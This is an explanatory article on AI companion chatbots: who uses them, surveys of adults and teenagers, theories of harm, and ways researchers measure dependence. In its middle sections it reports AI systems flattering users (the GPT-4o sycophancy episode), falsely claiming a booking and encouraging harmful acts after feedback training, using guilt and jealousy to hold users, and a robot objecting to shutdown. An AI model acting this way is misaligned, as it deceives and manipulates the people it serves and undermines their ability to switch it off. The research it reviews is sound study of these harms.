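# Harms of AI companions and sexual role-play chatbots, and how they rank among AI safety priorities

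## What AI companions are and who uses them

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, confidant or romantic partner, whether or not it was designed for that. The user writes or speaks to it and it answers in character, sometimes over months or years. Microsoft launched an early example, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and the American app Replika followed in 2017. AI companions spread quickly after 2022, when large language models made chatbots fluent enough to talk about nearly anything. Some people also use them for sexual role-play, which users often call erotic role-play or ERP, an interactive story with sexual content in which the chatbot plays a character.

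Parents, clinicians and legislators worry about what these attachments do to people. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, focus instead on the danger that far more capable systems might kill people on a vast scale or end human civilisation. People who work on AI disagree about how much attention the effects of these attachments deserve compared with that danger.

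### How a companion works

AI companions run on large language models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, such as books and websites, to predict which words are likely to come next, and the model produces a reply by making that prediction repeatedly. Its replies therefore depend on probability, and JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, pointed out in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given message. That makes it hard to guarantee that a companion will never produce something harmful.

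A persona is a written description that tells a general model which character to play. It gives the character's name, history, way of talking and relationship to the user. The app inserts this text before the conversation each time it calls the model, usually without showing it to the user. Because a persona is only text, someone with no technical skill can write one in a few minutes, and one model can play any number of characters.

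Developers also train the model further on conversation. They may give it sample dialogues in the style they want, or reward replies that people rate highly or that keep people talking. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper, lists the pursuit of engagement among the possible causes of harm and cites XiaoIce as a companion whose makers explicitly optimised for it.

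A language model doesn't remember past conversations by itself. The app stores them and adds material from them, such as recent messages, a summary and a list of facts about the user, to the text the model processes before it replies. This is how a companion can ask about yesterday's job interview. Many apps also add a synthetic voice or an animated figure. The user experiences the model, memory, voice and figure as one character, but the company can change any of them overnight.

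### Types of product and how they make money

Replika is the best-known dedicated companion app. Each user creates a single companion, chooses its name and looks, and talks to it over time. Basic chat is free, and a paid subscription adds features that have at times included voice calls, a romantic relationship setting and sexual role-play.

On Character.AI, users write and publish characters and chat with those that other people have made, from anime heroes to imaginary therapists and boyfriends. The company's rules forbid explicit sexual content, but *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that testers from the American child-safety organisation Common Sense Media easily obtained sexual material when they tested Character.AI, Replika and a similar app called Nomi.

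Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, though its platform is still running. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million a month and at times less than $1 million. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month from January to August 2026.

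Each conversation adds to computing costs, as PYMNTS observed in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), so a company that charges a flat subscription makes less profit from a heavy user than from a light one. Companies that rely on advertising or in-app purchases gain from heavy use, because each extra hour is another chance to sell something. A company's incentive to keep people talking therefore depends partly on how it charges, although subscription companies also want users attached enough to renew.

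xAI (now SpaceXAI) put companions inside a larger product. Ani, an animated young woman in the style of Japanese cartoons, appeared in the company's Grok app in July 2025, at first as a benefit for paying subscribers. Sexual role-play was part of the character from the start. Knox and colleagues describe it as flirtatious and sexually explicit, and add that the iPhone version of Grok reportedly carried an age rating of 12 at the time.

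ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants. Their makers sell them to subscribers and businesses, mainly for information and work, but people also confide in them, and some treat them as friends or partners. The makers have mostly prohibited sexual content, although OpenAI said in October 2025 that it planned an adult mode for ChatGPT.

JCOTS defines a "companion chatbot" as a product designed and marketed for emotional support or social interaction. It concluded, however, that the distinction has little use for policy, because the risks arise from language models and design features that companion chatbots share with other chatbots. Knox and colleagues instead count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. By this definition, ChatGPT is a companion for some of its users, so counting only the customers of companion apps would miss a large part of AI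 companion use.

### How many people use them

The newest large survey of adults comes from the Pew Research Center, which questioned 5,119 Americans in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% use chatbots, 10% use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship, which would be around ten million people. Only 3% use Character.AI. According to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 20% of people under 30 use chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of people aged 65 and over.

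Pew did not define "companionship" for its respondents, so two people who both tell ChatGPT about their day every evening might answer differently. The 10% and the 4% can also overlap, because Pew asked about each use separately. JCOTS says 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, apparently by adding the two, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 14%. JCOTS also cites a British survey by the government's AI Security Institute, in which around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Because the surveys asked different questions, the gap between a tenth and a third can't confidently be attributed to nationality.

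The most quoted figure for teenagers is that 72% have used an AI companion at least once. It comes from Robb and Mann, who surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. They also found that 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one every day. But the teenagers first read a broad definition, which described companions as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with", gave chatting about one's day as an example, and included ChatGPT and Claude when people use them as companions.

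Pew's survey of the same age group suggests how much Robb and Mann's definition of a companion mattered. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 64% of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed in September and October 2025 used chatbots of any kind. That is lower than the share Robb and Mann had counted as companion users several months earlier, so growth cannot explain the difference. Some of it may be because Robb and Mann asked about any past use. The two surveys agree closely when they ask about a specific use. In Robb and Mann's sample, 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, and in Pew's, 12% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

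Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it (about 32% of all the children surveyed). A quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. The 37% is higher than Pew's earlier 12%, but it would include a child who mentioned a bad day once, so it is unclear how much of the increase reflects new habits.

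| Americans surveyed | Reported use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Any use of a companion, broadly defined | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| Aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Any social or relationship purpose | 33% | Robb and Mann |
| Aged 13–17, spring 2025 | As a friend or best friend | 9% | Robb and Mann |
| Aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Romantic or flirtatious interaction | 8% | Robb and Mann |
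| Aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
| Aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| Aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users | Common Sense Media |
| Adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Adults, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% | Gottfried and colleagues |

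The rows near one in ten give a better estimate than the 72% figure of how many teenagers have something like an artificial friend or partner. In Robb and Mann's survey, 46% of respondents regarded companions as tools or programs, and 80% of those who used companions spent more time with real friends than with companions.

Company records offer a rough check on the survey figures. Character.AI has more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to state attorneys general who oppose the sale of its data (reported in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Pew found that 9% of teenagers used the platform (reported in Volvoikar, 2025, *Almost Two-Thirds of Teens Are Using AI Chatbots. ChatGPT is Winning*). That is about 1.9 million of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, close to the attorneys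 general's count, though children give false birth dates and one person can hold several accounts. The adult numbers fit less well. Pew's figure of 3% of adults implies some eight million users, against about 19 million remaining accounts, many of which are presumably idle. Pew surveyed the teenagers shortly before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, so the share of teenagers using it now is probably lower.

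### The harms and benefits at issue

Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful when it leaves its user or someone else worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsible design. Emotional dependence means that a user needs the chatbot in order to feel all right, becomes distressed without it and has trouble cutting down. Users become isolated if time with a companion replaces time with other people. Manipulation is influence that bypasses the user's own reasoning through guilt, fear, deception or other pressure. Sexual harm here means sexual content that a user did not want or is too young for. The most serious allegation, made in court by bereaved families, is that chatbots contributed to self-harm and suicide. Users can also suffer loss when a company removes or sharply changes a chatbot they are attached to.

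Users report benefits too. Among the teenage companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, 39% had used social skills from these conversations in real life, most often to start a conversation. Some valued a listener that is always available (17%) or does not judge them (14%). But a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Knox and colleagues list better emotional well-being, greater autonomy and better relationships with other people as possible benefits. They also mention simple voice agents used to help autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility.

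The public is more wary of chatbots' effects than chatbot users are. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think the opposite. Among people under 30, the heaviest users of chatbots for emotional support, 49% thought chatbots do more to hurt. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 72% of chatbot users thought chatbots neither helped nor hurt their own relationships with other people, 13% thought they helped and 15% thought they hurt. But most of these users use chatbots for searching and work, so their answers are weak evidence about the few who use them for company.

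In Common Sense Media's survey of children, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. This link does not show whether heavy use makes children lonely or lonely children seek out AI. Researchers call the second possibility self-selection, meaning that people who choose companions may already differ from those who do not.

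### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or seriously harms a very large number of people. Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects, for example under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

AI safety researchers have concentrated on the risk of extinction mainly because nobody would be left to correct a fatal mistake with a much more powerful AI system. When an app hurts people, society can notice and change the app or the law. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, so people who give weight to future generations see even a small reduction in its probability as very valuable. And for years hardly anyone worked on the problem, so early researchers thought one more person could achieve more there than on harms that courts, regulators and journalists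 were already looking into.

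## Theories of how a companion could harm or help its user

A map by Knox and colleagues links eight causes to traits of a companion, and those traits to harms. The causes include commercial incentives, the text a model learns from, and product cycles too short for anyone to test what happens late in a relationship. The harms range from wasted money to worse relationships with other people and death. Knox and colleagues looked for traits in real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and kept those they found plausibly harmful. They analyse four traits in detail and mention fourteen others briefly. They present every link as a hypothesis for others to test, and don't estimate how strong any link is.

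### Four traits that might do harm

A relationship with a companion has no natural end. Friends drift apart, move away or die, but a chatbot can remain available for as long as its company runs it, so a user who wants the relationship to end has to end it. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who agonised over what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it, and cite others who felt guilty about deleting theirs. They suggest that designers build in a gentle ending. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, for example, grew up, found a partner and moved out.

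Knox and colleagues admit that an endless relationship may be no worse than human relationships, since bereavement and break-ups hurt too. They still count the trait as harmful because their definition of harm lets them compare a companion with a better-designed one. By that standard, a companion could leave a lonely person far happier than having nobody to talk to and still be harmful, because a better version was possible. This standard is reasonable for a designer, but a legislator deciding whether to allow companions at all also needs to compare them with having no companion.

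Users can also lose their companion. A company may go bankrupt, lose interest or change the model so much that users no longer recognise the character, and some users have grieved when this happened. Knox and colleagues propose insurance to keep the servers running, or contracts that require a company to release its code.

A companion with high attachment anxiety behaves like an insecure partner, who complains when the user is away and resents the user's friends. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose, who had just described himself as happily married, that he and his wife did not love each other. This trait is a good one to follow through the whole map:

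1. A company earns more when people talk for longer, so its developers train the model to keep them talking.
2. The model has learned from novels and internet forums how jealous lovers talk. Some users also ask for such a character, and Character.AI has offered one called "possessive boyfriend".
3. Jealous or needy replies keep some users from logging off, so training makes those replies more common.
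4. A user stays in to avoid upsetting the companion, sees friends less and becomes unhappier.
5. If enough people do this, chatbots gain influence over what people believe and value, and other people lose it.

Any of these steps could fail. Users might find a jealous chatbot tiresome and delete it, or enjoy the jealousy as a story and go out anyway. Researchers could test this by giving some people a needy companion and others one that tells them to enjoy the evening with their friends, then counting how often each group goes out. Knox and colleagues recommend the second kind of companion.

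Finally, companions can make users protective of them. In one experiment that Knox and colleagues cite, people were more likely to leave a robot switched on if it had fearfully objected to being switched off, and many gave compassion as their reason. Knox and colleagues worry about what they call the empathic shutdown problem, in which people grow so fond of an AI system that they refuse to turn it off even though they believe it is dangerous. This problem links their account of companion harms to catastrophic risk. The researchers leave open whether some AI systems might deserve protection.

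In *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness*, Raedler, Swaroop and Pan argue that many of the harms observed so far are foreseeable and preventable results of technical design choices. Training a model on its users' approval is a useful test of this view, because OpenAI has published an account of how that choice went wrong.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the kind of training that can cause it. Developers give the model a prompt and have it write responses. They score each response with several reward signals, which might measure whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. They then adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeat the process many times.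 The model gradually learns to produce whatever scores well, including things the developers never meant to reward.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway on 24 and 25 April, then began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode,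 blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account can't establish how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) isolates the effect of training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in an idealised mathematical model. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies and corrects it in 80%. If every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction, agreement rises to about 40% when β is 1 and about 65% when β is 2. A modest preference among raters can therefore make a chatbot agree much more often, provided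 it sometimes agreed before training.

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often publicly available reward models, which are programs that predict human ratings, score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger batch increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. So training on approval doesn't always make a model sycophantic, and for most of these questions it would have made the model more truthful. But a rater could look up the answers to these questions, which isn't possible for a question like whether a user's sister is being unfair.

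User ratings are another reason to expect companions to do worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias grows when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button, because someone with a false belief will tend to favour a reply that agrees with it.

Developers can train a companion on return visits instead of ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to reject low-scoring replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. People may have stayed because the replies were better, but this method equally rewards replies that keep them talking through flattery or guilt.

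Optimising a chatbot harder for user feedback may produce manipulation and deception as well as flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes chatbots trained on feedback in simulated conversations. One learned to falsely claim it had made a booking, since this could earn good feedback in the short term. Another learned to encourage harmful actions when these would improve the user's later ratings.

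### Attachment and caregiving

Leaving a companion can be painful. Flattery doesn't explain this, though it may explain why people enjoy companions. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, uses attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and their carers. Attachment has four markers: people try to stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when separated, go to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to explore the world on their own. De Freitas argues that users of companions show all four, though he calls the evidence for the last one the most tentative.

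He also calls companions "hyper" attachment objects because he argues that they should provoke unusually strong attachment. He lists seven features that strengthen attachment or the urge to give care: responding, seeming to empathise, being available on demand, appearing to have an inner life, validating feelings, not judging and eliciting care. He credits only companions with all seven, since pets lack empathy and validation, and humans are neither always available nor reliably non-judgmental. The comparison is theoretical, and the list omits features such as a shared physical life, which would favour humans and pets.

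People have one motivational system for seeking comfort and another for giving it. De Freitas's more original claim is that a companion engages both when it expresses sadness that its user is leaving. To leave, the user has to give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to need help. This would explain how the needy and vulnerable companions that worry Knox and colleagues could keep users in conversations they no longer enjoy.

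The claim yields two predictions. Strengthening people's attachment to a companion, for instance through personalisation, should make its guilt appeals better at keeping them in the conversation. And if companions replace human contact by taking up care that users would otherwise give to other people, users who feel responsible for their companion should withdraw from others more than users who seek as much comfort from theirs but feel less responsible for it.

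De Freitas would remove simulated distress from companions but keep their constant availability, validation and empathy, which he thinks support secure attachment. Knox and colleagues, however, suspect that unconditional friendliness is itself harmful, because people who never encounter friction may lose their tolerance for it in others. Which view is right depends on how using a companion affects a person's other relationships.

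### Displacement and compensation

Long before AI companions, researchers debated whether the internet harms or helps its users. *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) contrasts two hypotheses about teenagers who chat online. The displacement hypothesis is that chatting takes time from existing friends, which weakens those friendships and lowers well-being. The stimulation hypothesis is that chatting leads to more time with friends and better friendships. The stimulation hypothesis doesn't apply directly to companions, because the user isn't chatting with a human friend.

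Defenders of companions usually appeal to compensation instead, arguing that a chatbot gives people who have few friends, or are too anxious to approach anyone, some of the support that others get from people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* draws the implication that a companion should matter most to people with thin social networks. Many defenders add that a shy user can practise a difficult conversation with a companion, without embarrassment, and then have it with a real person. For this to work, the user has to be practising on purpose, and the companion has to point out mistakes, which a sycophantic one won't do. The difficulty also has to lie in what the user says, since a text chatbot can't hear how they say it.

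Interviews with users support both hypotheses, though they can't show how often each effect occurs. Nearly all the Replika users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, and most saw AI as a supplement to other people. But one participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and others were spending more time with their companions and less with friends. The paper suggests that companions draw attention away from human relationships and also make the compromises those relationships require seem less worthwhile.

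The hypotheses make different predictions, though a simple survey can't tell them apart:

| Kind of study | If companions displace people | If companions compensate for absent people |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of a companion against no companion | The companion group sees other people less and ends up lonelier | The companion group feels less lonely, especially those with few friends, and sees others as much as before (or more, if practice works) |
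| Survey at one time | Heavy users are lonelier and see fewer people | The same, because lonely people seek companions out |
| Survey repeated over time | Use rises first, then human contact falls | Human contact is low first, then use rises |

Both hypotheses could also be true of the same person. A companion might relieve its user's loneliness at first but leave them with fewer friends after two years. A four-week trial would then show only the benefit, because it would end before the harm appeared.

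*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits displacement, but the study measured in-person time only at the second survey, so it can't establish which came first. The more engaged users may have been seeing few people all along. The effect was very small. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with a fall in well-being of 0.02 standard deviations through reduced in-person time. The paper concludes that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. However, the part of the link that reduced contact didn't explain was about three times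 as large (0.06), though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

*In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (Sotala, 2023) gives a fuller argument for compensation. Kaj Sotala, who disclosed that he worked for a company that makes coaching chatbots, compares emotional needs to hunger. A starving person thinks only about food, and a very lonely person may be too desperate or too afraid of rejection to date successfully. A chatbot that eases that loneliness could make it easier to approach people. Sotala expects most apparent addiction to be infatuation, which fades once the need has been met for a while.

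If he is right, heavy use should often decline. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 439 people twice. By the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots, but those who had used them most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue. This is some evidence against the hunger analogy, although a contented user might also keep a companion for years, as people keep pets.

### Would competition favour wholesome companions?

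Even if a well-made companion would help people, companies might not make one. In a comment on Sotala's post, Raemon predicted that people would drift towards AI relationships because they take less effort, so fewer would look for human partners (others raised the effect on birth rates). Sotala replied that companions might come to encourage their users to date. Sotala's reasons were that people already used chatbots in large part for help with doing things elsewhere, and that users who can tell a companion anything will also tell it that they want a fuller life. Sotala also argued that if a company built a manipulative companion, users would find out and move to a better one.

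Raemon thought this was far too optimistic and asked what companies have a financial incentive to build. Facebook had kept its users despite a huge backlash, and lotteries survive even though critics have long called them a tax on people who are bad at math. Raemon also expected companion users to start out in worse psychological shape than average, and so to be less able to break a bad habit.

Sotala preferred to compare companions with computer games, and considered Facebook almost the worst possible comparison. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, whereas a chatbot is just as useful if nobody else has it. Some games exploit compulsive players, but anyone who dislikes one can buy another, and small studios make plenty of good ones. He conceded that some people would get hooked on companions, probably about as many as already ruin their lives with other things,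 and expected that share to shrink.

Sotala is right that switching is easier, at least until a user has years of shared history with one character. Raemon's point about incentives is stronger for companies that make their money from advertising or in-app purchases than for those that charge a flat subscription.

In 2025 Sotala returned to the discussion, more pessimistic after reading about the thousands of enthusiastic user reviews of the sycophantic GPT-4o. He still thought companions were unlike Facebook, which people used while hating it, but they now reminded him of communities held together by bad reasoning, whose members sincerely believe the group is good for them. Social disapproval helps limit vices that people recognise as vices, but it may do little to limit the use of a chatbot that its users consider wise and kind.

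This undermines his earlier argument from easy switching. If people prefer flattery and mistake it for help, they can leave an honest companion for a flattering one as easily as the other way round. The reviews came from people keen enough to write them, so they don't show what most users want. Users in OpenAI's test also liked the update, which is somewhat better evidence, but the test was small. OpenAI withdrew a popular version within days, which suggests that a company with a reputation to protect won't always give users what they rate highly. A small companion app that depends on its most devoted customers might have kept it.

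## How researchers measure dependence and emotional harm

Researchers need to measure loneliness, dependence and human contact to find out whether AI companions displace other people or make up for their absence. Most give users questionnaires. Others search stored conversations for signs of attachment, or send a chatbot emotional messages and score its replies.

### Questionnaires

The best-known measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 1978. People rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for positively worded statements and average the answers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) used an eight-item version in a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 adults,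 who averaged 2.22 at the start. The trial also measured how much participants socialised, on a scale from 0 to 5, because how lonely people feel doesn't always match how many friends they have.

Psychologists originally wrote affective dependence scales about relationships between people, and chatbot researchers adapted them by replacing the partner with a chatbot. One adapted item, "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness", can be hard to answer about ordinary use of ChatGPT, though it would make sense to a Replika user whose companion became less affectionate after an update. AI dependence scales cover reliance in general, and problematic-use scales cover compulsive use and its harms, such as lost sleep and abandoned hobbies. The last three items in the table use the wording for young adults from *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani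 and colleagues, 2026).

| Instrument | Sample item | Score for each item |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | "I lack companionship" | 1–4 |
| Affective Dependence Scale, adapted | "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 1–5 |
| AI Dependence Scale | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 1–4 |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 1–4 |

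Higher scores mean more loneliness, dependence or problematic use. Most people score close to the minimum for dependence and problematic use. After a week of chatbot use, participants in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence and 1.20 out of 4 for problematic use. A small rise in such an average could mean that everyone changed slightly or that a few people changed a lot.

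A high score isn't a diagnosis either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but found too little evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They are more cautious than De Freitas, who argues that companion users already show all four markers of attachment.

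### Time, enjoyment and need

Time spent is the easiest thing to measure, since companies log it, but it is a weak indicator of how much a user needs the companion. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening might forget about it on holiday, while someone who talks for ten minutes a night might be distraught when the app shuts down.

Addiction researchers also separate liking something from wanting it, because a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. If De Freitas is right about guilt appeals, a companion could keep people talking after they stop enjoying the conversation. The questionnaires above don't distinguish well between liking and wanting. For example, someone happily reading a novel could truthfully report being "fully absorbed" in it. A user can also lose human contact without feeling craving or distress, because the companion fills the evenings when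 friends used to visit.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who could talk about anything. Whether personal conversation seems better or worse than unrestricted conversation therefore depends on which of these outcomes researchers measure.

### What young adults mean by dependence

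Milton and colleagues compared the scales with people's own judgement. In summer 2025 they questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. These 74 tended to score higher on the dependence items than the others, so the scales ranked people in roughly the right order. But even these 74 mostly rejected the statements. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the strongest possible disagreement. Counting only people who agreed with that item would have missed at least half of the 74.

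Frequency of chatbot use had the strongest correlation with self-reported dependence of any item in the study (0.53, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Dependent participants typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Growth in use also correlated with dependence (0.35), but session length (0.17) and time since first use (0.21) did so only weakly. Milton and colleagues point out that some American states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. Such a rule could easily miss someone who uses a chatbot for a minute at a time, forty times a day.

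They conclude that researchers should rebuild the scales around users' experience. Their participants associated dependence with turning to a chatbot first for everything, saving effort, and handing over schoolwork, decisions and sometimes emotions. But only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT depends on it but may feel nothing for it, so the emotional scales may adequately measure a narrower kind of dependence. The questionnaire also gave glasses as an example of something people "depend" on, to avoid suggesting that dependence is always bad. This may have made some participants more willing to call themselves dependent. The same comparison among Replika users would be more informative about companions.

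### Searching chat logs for attachment

People may not notice or admit their own dependence, so some researchers study their conversations with chatbots. They give a language model a piece of conversation and a question about it, and the model answers yes, no or unsure. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers that work this way. One of the questions is whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie".

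Five broad classifiers first check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. If one of them flags the conversation, the program runs the narrower classifiers linked to that one, which look for specific signs such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Most conversations contain little emotion, so running the broad classifiers first saves a great deal of computing.

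No human reads the conversations, which protects users' privacy but makes mistakes harder to find. Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers against a small set of internal examples and found that the classifiers' results correlated with users' survey answers. They use the output to describe general patterns and expect errors in individual conversations.

In one version of the method, a single flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, so long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 63% of those with a hundred. Heavy users could therefore look more attached just because they write more. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis. For their large study of ChatGPT users, the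 classifiers judged each conversation as a whole.

### A taxonomy of relational risks

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, separate how people rely on a companion from whether it hurts them. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, including treating the AI as a genuine companion, letting it judge one's feelings, claiming that it understands better than any human, and returning to it compulsively. A second list has 35 harms to the user, to particular relationships or to wider social life. A harm counts only if it is linked to the AI, so grief that a user brings to the conversation from elsewhere does not count.

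The researchers applied both lists to conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded 41 transcripts that were only role-play, which left 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five researchers independently labelled each transcript, message by message, then reviewed one another's labels and kept those with majority support. Their agreement before this review was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

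At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The 63% is easy to misread because 62% of all the labels were for sharing one's private life or treating the AI as a genuine companion. Nguyen and colleagues stress that telling a chatbot that your parents are fighting, for example, is not a sign of a problem on its own. The more worrying behaviours were rare. Five messages suggested that the user needed other people less, and one described compulsively returning to the chatbot. Transcripts are also a poor way to detect either behaviour, since people seldom say that they have stopped seeing their friends.

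Harms appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%), though some of these are debatable. One transcript is largely a fictional break-up, although the researchers had tried to exclude pure storytelling. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user to see a therapist, and she despaired because she couldn't afford one. Her despair was linked to the chatbot's suggestion, but it is hard to call the suggestion harmful.

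Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the 14 behaviours automatically. Each model judged one message for one behaviour at a time, with up to five messages on either side for context. The researchers scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt passed both their F1 threshold of 0.70 and a second threshold that also took account of messages without the behaviour. The best scores for these 12 ranged from 0.70 for treating the AI as a genuine companion to 1.00 for feeling less alone, which occurred only seven times. No combination found any cases of the other two behaviours, compulsive return and needing other people less.

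These scores are optimistic because the researchers picked the best of many combinations using the same data on which they reported the scores. They also built test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, but in the actual transcripts, users let the AI judge their feelings in about one message in 150. False alarms are a much bigger problem when true cases are that rare, and true cases are even rarer among users of a general chatbot.

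### Counting attached users across a platform

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Gizmodo calculated that this is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. The estimate is meant to capture signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is much narrower than most of the behaviours on Nguyen and colleagues' list.

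Imagine a detector that catches 90% of attached users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 0.15% of a million users are attached, it produces these results:

| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 49,925 | 51,275 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 948,575 | 948,725 |
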